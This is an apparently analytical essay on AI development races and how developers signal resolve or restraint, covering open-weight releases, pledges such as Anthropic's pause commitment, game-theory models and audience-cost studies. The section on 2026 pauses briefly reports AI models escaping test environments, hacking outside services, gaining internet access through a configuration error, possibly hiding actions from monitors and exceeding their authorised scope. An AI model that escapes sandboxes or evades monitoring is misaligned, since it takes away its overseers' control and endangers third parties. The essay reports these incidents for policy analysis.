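| 2025 | Llama 4 | Open, but Meta delayed the largest version, Behemoth |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open |

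Özcan and colleagues note that Llama 4 fell short of expectations. Meta had championed openness in writing in 2024, but by August 2025 it was citing "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models.

Meta followed with Muse Spark in April 2026, offering it only through its own applications and a paid interface. The model came close to the frontier, scoring 155.1 on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to combine many tests of ability, compared with 157.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro from the previous month. So Meta closed its weights when it had a model worth selling, as Qiu and colleagues would predict. But on the day of the release, Zuckerberg said that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

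The first of these was Muse Glimmer, released on 10 August. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta distilled from Muse by training the small model to imitate the large one. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets people use and modify it commercially. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay alongside the model and criticised American restrictions that he thought would benefit foreign developers.

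Meta also promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Nine weeks later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters. It can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, so a user doesn't need a data centre, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

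Meta stopped releasing model weights openly and resumed within about four months, and its planned spending on computing capacity rose in between. These were changes in how Meta distributes its models, and it would have been a mistake to read the first as a retreat from the race or the second as a new commitment to it.

### What OpenAI gave up with gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open language model in five years, on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved the release of gpt-oss partly because the model was less capable than the best closed models.

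The larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scores 150.0. A Qwen3 model whose weights Alibaba had published less than two weeks before gpt-oss came out scores 145.8. The margins of error overlap, so gpt-oss may not have been weaker than Qwen3, but there is no sign that it was far ahead of models people could already download. Epoch's estimates imply that OpenAI used about 13 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as to train gpt-oss, though Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

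OpenAI therefore gave up very little income and kept its most important model closed. It could make a similar release every year regardless of its plans for frontier models, so the release is almost no evidence of its resolve. Meta gave up more in October 2026, because it published a version of the model line it had kept closed.

### What a leader could achieve by stopping

Open release could also keep developers in the race by making it less useful for any of them to stop. Suppose a developer thinks each month of delay before dangerous systems arrive is worth 1 point, and that it would lose 10 points by stopping. It should stop if stopping would delay those systems by a year, but not if others would catch up in four months.

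Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's October 2025 estimate of the lag, listed on its *Open-weight models* page, was around three months.

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares results on public tests with results on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. It concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it seven or eight months. Some of the difference might arise because the companies hosting open models for testers run them badly. For cyber capabilities, which matter more for safety than an overall average, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind.

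If only the leading company stopped, its closed competitors would probably overtake it before any open model did. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 both scored above 156. If every closed developer stopped and open developers kept up their pace, an open model would match the best closed one in perhaps four to eight months. In the example, stopping would not be worthwhile in either case.

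But the four-month lag measures how quickly open developers follow while the leaders are still advancing. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148.2 in January 2026, less than two points below GPT-5. Epoch roughly estimates that it used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training computation. Moonshot may have found more efficient methods itself, or it may have learned from what the leaders had shown to be possible or trained on the output of closed models. The scores alone can't show how much it depended on the leaders. If open developers depend heavily on the leaders, a stop at the frontier would slow them too and achieve much more than a four-month lag suggests.

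A release matters only to the extent that it shortens the time others need to catch up. Meta claims that Muse Spark Open is the most capable *American* open model. If stronger Chinese weights were already public, the release changed little for anyone willing to use them. An open model well ahead of all the others would do more to discourage a rival from stopping, but its developer would also give up more by releasing it.

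### The industry's defence of open weights

More than 200 organisations defended open release in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. They argued that open weights spread the benefits of AI, increase competition and save customers from depending on one supplier. They conceded that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail or be stolen. They asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to treat distillation as a largely legitimate technique.

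Meta, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all signed, while Anthropic is not on the list. The signatories include companies that publish their best models and companies that keep theirs closed, so a signature does not show whether a company publishes its best models, and it does not oblige the company to publish anything. Many of the other signatories sell chips, cloud services or software, and would profit from free models regardless of who made them.

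The letter could still affect the race by influencing the law. If governments follow its advice, developers will remain free to publish stronger models and learn from each other's work, and a later agreement to stop would need more participants. *Beyond the Binary* proposes instead that the evidence for a model's safety should determine how openly its developer may release it. Weaker models could then still circulate freely, while the models that a joint stop would most need to cover would stay under control.

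### Whether open release calms a race

A rival may also find an open release reassuring. If A gives its models away, B has less to fear from A's success because B will share in it. In the earlier example from Tan's model, a player deploys AGI once its value is above 2. Guaranteeing the follower 25% of that value would raise the threshold to 4, and guaranteeing 40% would raise it to 10.

For this to work, B must expect A to publish the system that wins the race. A's past releases can't give B that assurance, because A decides again each time. Both Meta and OpenAI have kept models closed when they were near the frontier. A could also use a system for months before publishing it, which would worry a state that feared a military surprise. And if the system were dangerous in the wrong hands, publishing it would spread the danger along with the benefits.

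A smaller prize could weaken A's resolve too, as in the example where a strong free model leaves the successor earning only 45. B might then read the release as a sign that A no longer expects to win. Or B might conclude that only the newest model will earn anything, and so train its own next model faster.

Financial markets offer some evidence that investors distinguish between open and closed releases. Björkegren examined 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it, yields on long-term US government bonds typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points for closed models and rose by about the same amount for open ones. The difference did not seem to depend on how good the models were or whether they came from China.

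In theory, yields rise when people expect faster growth, because they have less need to save if they will be richer, and also when they think they may not live to spend their savings. Yields might instead rise around open releases because many more firms borrow for their own AI projects. Björkegren warns that the sample is small, that the rise around open releases is sometimes hard to distinguish from the general trend, and that release dates may coincide with other news. Shares in American technology companies closely tied to AI may also have done worse around open releases, which would fit the idea of a smaller prize, but those results were too noisy to be very confident in.

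## Public promises to race or to stop

A developer can also publicly announce what it will do. An announcement takes little money or effort, so a rival should ask who would punish the developer for breaking its word, and how. Punishment works only if the audience notices the breach and minds it. Suppose a developer would gain 10 by breaking a promise and lose 30 if its audience recognised the breach. If the chance of recognition is one in four, the expected loss is 7.5, so the developer will break the promise. If the chance is three in four, the expected loss is 22.5, so it will keep the promise. A vague promise can therefore be weak even when many people care about it, because a breach is harder to recognise.

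### Vows to race

In September 2026, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. If he changed course, opponents could embarrass him and AI companies that had counted on him could withdraw their support. But voters might well forgive him for changing course after a serious accident. He could also require safety tests and deny that they were brakes.

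Trump's vow is about what the government will do to developers, and any developer can still quit. A rival can infer that the government is less likely to force an American company out of the race, but not that the company's owners would keep going if money ran short. National plans don't show that developers will stay in the race either. The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, but a government can claim to be winning on chip exports or on the number of firms using AI, whatever happens at the frontier.

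Companies make similar vows in their missions. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocating safety would not be enough. People who join a company because of such a mission may resign if it stops building, so a mission can create an audience cost through the staff it attracts. The wording itself binds OpenAI very little, since the company changed its mission statement six times in nine years and dropped the word "safely" when it restructured into a for-profit company (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*).

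### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

In its charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI said it would settle the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

If OpenAI kept this promise, it would stop competing, but AI development wouldn't necessarily slow down, because its researchers would be helping the other project to finish. The promise is also hard to enforce. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a competitor shared its values, and informed people could honestly put the chance of success within two years at 20% or at 70%, so outsiders could hardly tell whether OpenAI had broken its word. A competitor that believed the promise would have a reason to race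 harder, since OpenAI was offering to yield to a project that got close enough.

OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that do not mention stepping aside (Euronews, 2026). Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. In *Our principles*, OpenAI promises to be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. This makes changes easier for outsiders to notice, but it also gives them reason to expect changes. The 2018 charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether its promise to step aside stands.

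### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic made a more precise promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023, a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before reaching that level, and could resume once they were ready. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

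The pledge always had an escape clause. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic broadened the clause in the second version so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the American government to regulate. With several companies at the frontier, a competitor could quite easily have met that condition.

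On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. It still commits to some safeguards, including its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. But it presents stronger measures, such as security good enough to keep hostile states from stealing model weights, as recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, newer models were available. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable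 to build some of the highest safeguards alone. RAND had described the strictest security standard as "currently not possible".

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Any promise that takes effect only when the developer says its conditions have been met has this weakness. A larger penalty for breaking the promise makes the developer more reluctant to admit that the promise applies.

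Some people did try to punish Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. He added that the company had always been able to revise the policy. In the LessWrong discussion of the piece, one critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Another believed that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised by how few specific accounts he had seen of who promised what to whom.

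The commentator Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely considered its commitments broken, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Such people can refuse to work for Anthropic or to defend it in public. Investors could do it more harm, but they seem not to have minded. Anthropic later raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. It might conceivably have raised more if it had kept the pledge, but there is no sign of a penalty large enough to outweigh the cost of a long pause.

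Anthropic probably benefited from deliberately restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels, because nobody could then point to a dangerous model it had trained in breach of its promise. A developer that expects to break a conditional promise usually does itself the least harm by breaking it before the condition is met.

The new policy also changes who has to move first. Under the old one, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. Two developers both following the old rule would keep their strong safeguards, because neither would see the other fall short. Under the new rule, they would both stay with weaker safeguards unless one had a clear lead, because each would be waiting for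 the other to strengthen first.

Dropping a promise to pause doesn't bind Anthropic to race. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. A rival can conclude only that Anthropic's policy is now less likely to make it stop. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, so a rival that shared their view would have learned little from the change. Williams and Freund came to see the change as better than keeping a commitment that Anthropic would not follow in practice. Their main worry about the rest of the industry is that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, may weaken their own pledges without offering more transparency in return.

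### Promises that depend on other developers

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, both spoke favourably of slowing down if others did too. A player in an assurance game would make this offer sincerely, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also make it, hoping to race on alone after its rival stopped. Unless the others slow down, nobody can tell whether either man would keep his word.

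An offer like this becomes more believable if the speaker also lets others check what he does. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators could raise the chance that outsiders recognise a broken promise, though they don't slow a developer down themselves. In the opening example, raising that chance was enough to make the developer keep its promise.

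Later that month, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A company that ignored it might face criticism from Trump or an awkward report from its auditor. A company that fully complied could still train models as fast as before.

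### The pauses of 2026

Developers interrupted some of their work in 2026, mostly in response to accidents rather than because a pledge required it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then paused several kinds of work, mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had also paused some training. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

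| Developer | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |

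OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that these pauses caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Many tests and training runs for Astra, its next model, had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI did not make any of this conditional on competitors doing the same, so it is evidently willing to interrupt its work alone, at least for a few weeks.

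However, smaller-scale training and evaluations continued in August, and OpenAI presented the interruption as preparation for more capable models. Even a developer determined to stay in the race has good reason to repair its security before continuing. Suppose B thinks OpenAI is equally likely to have high or low resolve. After an incident like September's, a resolved developer might have an 80% chance of pausing for 11 days and an unresolved one 90%. Seeing that pause would lower B's estimate that OpenAI is resolved only from 50% to 47%. If a resolved developer instead had a 5% chance of pausing for a year and an unresolved one 30%, seeing a year-long pause would lower B's estimate to 14%.

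OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its September pause, but didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, a competitor that relied on OpenAI's announcements could have believed that training was still paused. If two developers had agreed to stop together, a similar delay could let one gain several weeks on the other before anyone knew.

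OpenAI's conduct during the pause may be better evidence of its intentions than the pause itself. It set teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said the agents had not found an easy way to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them. It fixed the flaws and resumed training, so it seems unlikely to leave the race over a problem, even a serious one, that it believes it can fix.

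OpenAI also decides for itself when a repair is good enough. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

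At the end of September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' account of the report, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release loses more revenue than an 11-day pause, and OpenAI could not know when it would recover that revenue. But a developer can still use an unreleased model in its own research and to train a successor. Rivals should therefore treat the decision as evidence that OpenAI is cautious about giving customers access, and look for separate evidence about training.

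### The delayed release of Claude

Much earlier, Anthropic had built its first Claude chatbot but held it back until after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In a 2023 brief that used private companies' language models as one of three case studies of signalling, CSET praised Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to provoke. The Decoder quoted the passage in *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

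CSET classed the revenue that Anthropic gave up by delaying its model's release as an installment cost, one of the four types in Quek's scheme. It is an unusual example because Anthropic could end the cost at any time by releasing the model, and did so after a competitor released one first. The delay showed that Anthropic would lose money to avoid being first, but not that it would stay behind once someone else was first, let alone stop developing models.

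Anthropic then spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, and overtook it in some respects in late 2025 with an update to its coding tool. The delay can't explain all of that gap because Anthropic was also slower to work on reasoning models, for instance, and Amodei redirected researchers to them only around late 2024. But a competitor that took the delay as a sign of low resolve would have been badly wrong.

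The brief also caused trouble at OpenAI, because one of its co-authors, Helen Toner, sat on OpenAI's board. Altman objected to its criticism of his company and allegedly tried to have her removed. The board lost trust in him and dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned four and a half days later under pressure from Microsoft and the staff. Toner lost her seat. The dispute was more about honesty than speed, but it shows which audiences could impose penalties. A board that wanted a more cautious leader could not enforce its decision when the main investor and the employees opposed it.

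In April 2026, Anthropic again withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model and gave access only to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defences first. It later extended access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. As with the first Claude, Anthropic restricted the use of a model it had already trained.

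### Why restraint is harder to signal than resolve

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, the fullest treatment of this problem, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They consider a country that already has such systems or soon will, and explicitly leave aside the option of not developing superintelligence at all. Their conclusions are therefore about restraint in using AI and apply only partly to a promise to leave the race.

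The United States would want to reassure its adversaries because a frightened one might attack before it was too late. But an aggressive US government would want to reassure them even more than a restrained one would. Suppose avoiding such an attack is worth 10 to a restrained government. An aggressive one gains the same 10, plus the chance to dominate its rivals later, which it values at 50. The restrained government would spend up to 10 to appear restrained and the aggressive one up to 60, so the aggressive one would copy any spending the restrained one was willing to make.

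A developer can signal resolve by burning money, because a resolved developer gains more from being believed than an unresolved one and so would burn an amount that the unresolved one would not. This does not work for restraint, because a developer that lacks restraint gains more from being thought restrained than one that has it, and so would pay any amount the restrained one would.

A penalty for breaking the promise might work better, but it would have to be larger than the 50 the aggressive government hopes to gain. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A fine of $100 billion may look enormous today but trivial to a country whose economy AI has made many times larger. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings with the country that broke it, but a country with overwhelming power might no longer need their cooperation. Its own voters may not want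 to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if they benefit. Patell and Guest don't think the penalty would be zero, since a country might rather be admired than rule as a tyrant, but they doubt this would be enough.

Leaders also change, and so do their aims. If each of the next four presidents has an independent 90% chance of being restrained, there is only about a 66% chance that all four will be. An adversary may also suspect that power itself will make a leader more aggressive, and no one has held that much power before. Even a signal that perfectly revealed the current president's intentions would not resolve either worry.

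Patell and Guest consider stronger ways to commit. A government could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its promise, so the penalty would not depend on public anger. It could also try to build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities or refuse to use them against other countries. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a harmless-looking system might help with research that leads to a weapon or a less restrained successor. An adversary would also have to be sure that no secret systems existed, which might require tracking much of the computing capacity in the United States.

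They are more hopeful about adversaries who start out uncertain. Suppose an adversary would attack if it saw more than a 5% chance that the United States would use AI to destroy it. It estimates a 30% chance that AI can give one country overwhelming power, a 50% chance that the United States will get there first, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use that power to destroy it. Multiplied together, these give 6%, so it would attack. If diplomacy and institutional safeguards lowered the last figure to 30%, the total would be 4.5% and the adversary would hold back, even though it still distrusted the United States. Several weak signals together might achieve that reduction.

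A developer that promises to leave the race faces some of the same difficulties. If B stops in response, a developer that secretly continues has more to gain than one that honestly quits, so B has reason to doubt the promise. A developer resolved to race can accept a very large penalty for quitting and never incur it, because it never quits. But to prove it has stopped, even an honest developer must give up the models it would have built and perhaps sell its chips.

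The power shift problem is less severe for a promise to stop training. A promise not to misuse overwhelming power has to be kept after the developer acquires that power, while a promise to stop takes effect when investors, customers and governments can still punish the developer. If they can detect a hidden training run within weeks, ordinary penalties may be enough to deter cheating. Companies may have to reassure governments as well as each other. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, so China might not believe an American company's promise to stop unless Washington supported it.

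### When broken promises lead to sanctions

In theory, promises can work well if someone can punish those who break them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two developers each choose between safe and unsafe work. Safe work is slower and costs more. The first developer to finish wins a large prize, and they share it if they finish together. A developer that works unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

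With the values that Han and colleagues use in their main figures, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. If there is also a 50% risk of disaster, their formulas give these average payoffs per round, with the row player's payoff in each cell:

| | Other works safely | Other works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Work safely | 51 | 0.6 |
| Work unsafely | 76.2 | 38.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the wider model, developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been most successful. At this speed, when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, unsafe work spreads even though safe work would be better for everyone. Above that range, developers choose safety without any rules. Below it, unsafe work is better for both developers. At a 10% risk, two unsafe developers would each get about 69, while two safe ones would each get 51.

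Han and colleagues then let the developers make a pact. Before the race, each can offer to work safely, and the pact holds only if both agree. If one breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution can slow the offender down. In their examples, the sanction cuts the offender's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, below that of a developer working safely. A developer that punishes the offender also loses some speed, 0.3 in the example where the loss is smaller. A developer that refuses to join the pact can work unsafely without punishment.

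They find that such pacts benefit society in all three ranges of risk. Punishing every unsafe developer, with or without a pact, improves safety in the middle range but discourages useful risk-taking when the danger is low. Voluntary pacts avoid this because developers can still openly refuse. Refusing has a downside even without a sanction, since a partner who wanted a pact will then usually work unsafely too. A false promise is therefore worse than an honest refusal, much as Williams and Freund argued about Anthropic's pledge.

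This depends on several assumptions that real AI races may not meet. In the model, developers can see a breach soon after it happens and punish it while the race continues. No one had comparable power to slow Anthropic down after it dropped its pledge, and the White House accord gave no one such power. The model also covers only short races and assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster harmed everyone, as in the models of shared catastrophe, unsafe work would no longer be socially beneficial merely because developers gained from it. A developer's freedom to refuse a pact would also be harder to defend.

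No one in the model leaves the race. A developer that keeps the pact continues at the slower speed and can still share the prize. A pact to stop permanently would offer no prize to share, so the signatories would need another reason to keep it, such as fear of a catastrophe or a payment from those who benefit from the stop.

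## When signals of resolve are believed

An expensive or binding act can still fail to convince a rival, who may never hear about it or may attribute it to another motive. Researchers have tested how well threats between states overcome these obstacles, some by surveying voters and others by studying records of past crises. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the studies measure different things.

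### Six conditions

B has to be able to observe the act. Suppose a resolved developer always signs a ten-year contract for chips and an unresolved one never does, but B hears about such contracts only 60% of the time. If B starts with even odds and hears nothing, its estimate that A is resolved falls to 29%. A resolved developer that signs without B hearing of it therefore looks weaker than it would if nobody signed such contracts. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* makes the more general point that a signal's meaning depends just as much on the messages the sender didn't send.

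The act must also cost an unresolved developer more than it would gain by being believed. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, stresses that a dishonest sender would have to bear this cost, but an honest one need not. B can't observe what a dishonest sender would lose, so it has to guess. If A says that quitting would cost it $20 billion, but B suspects that A's supplier would settle for $5 billion, B will judge the signal by the lower figure even if the higher one is right.

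A signal of resolve is more believable when no ordinary motive explains the act equally well. Sawada and colleagues recount that NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said a large exercise in 2018 would strengthen the allies' ability to operate together and also send a clear message. Armies hold exercises for training anyway, so an adversary learns less from one than from an act with no other use. Yet Yoder counts usefulness as an advantage, because weapons benefit a state that will fight and do nothing for one that will back down. These points are compatible because a useful purchase can still signal resolve if it is useful *only* to a buyer that follows through, which is truer of ammunition than of chips that can also serve customers.

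B must also expect to notice if A undoes its commitment. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that A and its supplier privately agree to cancel their contract. After three years, the chance that the contract still stands is only 51%, even though B has seen nothing change. A commitment that A can only reverse in public is more credible, because B can rely on it until it hears of a reversal.

Fearon argued that a long-term commitment binds the leader who made it less directly than one made in a crisis, because leaders and circumstances change. A contract avoids the problem of a change in leader because it binds the company whoever runs it. B should still ask whose consent a new chief executive would need to get out of the contract.

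Finally, B must start out unsure whether A is resolved. Suppose resolved developers are four times as likely as unresolved ones to take the action A just took. If B thought there was a 50% chance that A was resolved, its estimate rises to 80%. If B started at 95%, it rises to 99%, and if B started at 2%, it rises to about 8%. In the earlier game of chicken, B yields if it thinks the chance that A is resolved is above 50%, so only the first of these changes would affect what B does.

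### What surveys show about audience costs

The best-known experimental evidence on audience costs comes from Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). Tomz presented Americans with hypothetical crises and compared their opinions of a president who stayed out with those of a president who made a threat and then backed down. People disapproved more of the president who backed down, and the difference grew with the level of escalation. It was especially clear among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on policy. Preliminary evidence suggested that people cared about the international reputation of their country or its leader.

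*The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States* reports a preregistered repeat of this audience-cost experiment and three others in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. Backing down reduced approval in all seven countries. Across about 14,000 respondents, the drop was 0.66 points on the study's scale, ranging from 0.29 in India to 0.91 in Germany. In the United States it was 0.64, less than half the 1.36 found in the original experiment, which had 451 participants. The effect seems real, but the first estimate of its size was probably too high.

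An audience cost can exist but be too small to bind a leader. A president who would lose ten points of approval by backing down and twenty by going to war still has a reason to back down. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz did not compare audience costs with the costs of war. To make this comparison, they ran two large survey experiments on representative samples and measured presidential approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war.

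Audiences also care about the policy itself. Chaudoin raises this objection to the theory in *Promises or policies* and tests it with a survey experiment on trade agreements. People may want their leader to keep his word, but they also have strong views on whether trade should be free, whatever he promised.

The people around an AI developer are likely to punish a broken promise most if they already wanted the promised policy. An investor who wants the company to keep training will readily forgive it for breaking a promise to stop, and an engineer who has always wanted a pause won't resign because the company broke a promise to race. But people who wanted the policy would have pressured the developer even without a promise, so the promise may add less to its commitment than their anger suggests.

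### Why the historical record looks different

Trachtenberg (2012) studied a dozen crises between great powers and found "little evidence" that audience costs were crucial in any of them. Quek notes that he had trouble finding a case where they mattered much. Snyder and Borghard (2011) raised similar doubts from case studies. Sawada and colleagues doubt that audience costs are large, partly because of such studies, and also cite a 2026 meta-analysis by Tang.

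Historical cases are a poor measure of how heavily leaders are punished for backing down, because a leader who expects heavy punishment will either carry out his threat or avoid making it. The leaders who do back down are probably those with the least to fear. Kurizaki and Whang (2015), in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, tried to correct for this by using a statistical model to estimate the costs leaders avoided as well as those they incurred. They found audience costs in various kinds of regime, but the costs were larger in democracies. In highly democratic states, they could be so large that a leader might prefer war to concessions.

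That estimate is only as reliable as the model's account of how leaders choose. Selection also explains missing punishments better than it explains missing influence. If audience costs often decided crises, either the leaders who made threats or those who received them should at least have worried about those costs, whether or not anyone was punished.

An audience cost can convince a rival only if the public dislikes the retreat, the leader fears that reaction enough to act differently, and the rival understands this. Tomz's experiment tests the first condition, while Trachtenberg looked for all three together. If each condition held in 60% of crises, independently of the others, all three would hold in only 22%. Tomz could therefore be right that audience costs are common even if Trachtenberg is right that they rarely decide a crisis.

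Leaders might also reason differently from the public, but in a 2018 study by Yarhi-Milo, Renshon and Kertzer, cited by Quek, a very senior group of respondents reacted to costly signals much as a national sample did. How much information people have may matter more. According to *Bringing the Public Back In*, survey experiments overstate effects because respondents get an unrealistic picture and have too little prior knowledge to weigh against it. A foreign minister can weigh a threat against years of intelligence reports, while someone who has read one paragraph about two imaginary countries has little else to go on.

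Disapproval did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge either. A rival that surveyed only the critics would have found an audience cost and overestimated how firmly the pledge bound the company.

### What senders mean and receivers infer

Even when senders behave as the theory predicts, receivers may not. In a 2016 study, Quek randomly assigned high or low resolve to the senders in a signalling game. Those with high resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signal was informative. But receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid for a signal. Many also believed threats that cost nothing, which deterred 51% of receivers in an online version of the game and 56% in a laboratory version at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

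In 2017, Quek asked 1,707 American adults about a country that threatens war over a piece of territory. Each person read about one of his four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
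| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three kinds, a small cost made the threat no more believable than no cost at all. The scores fell slightly, though this could be due to chance. This fits Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal shows a lack of resolve, because a resolved sender would have sent a bigger one. A developer that accepts a token penalty for leaving the race may therefore gain nothing from it, and might have done better to send no signal.

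The experiment does not show that reducible costs produce more belief in the end. Their scores rise steadily, but they start from the lowest score and finish about level with tied hands. A threat that costs nothing is the same threat in every row, yet its score ranges from 3.11 to 4.45, a bigger gap than the effect of raising a sunk cost from 0 to 10. Quek assigned people to the four versions at random, so the wording must account for most of that gap. This suggests that how a sender describes a commitment can matter as much as its cost.

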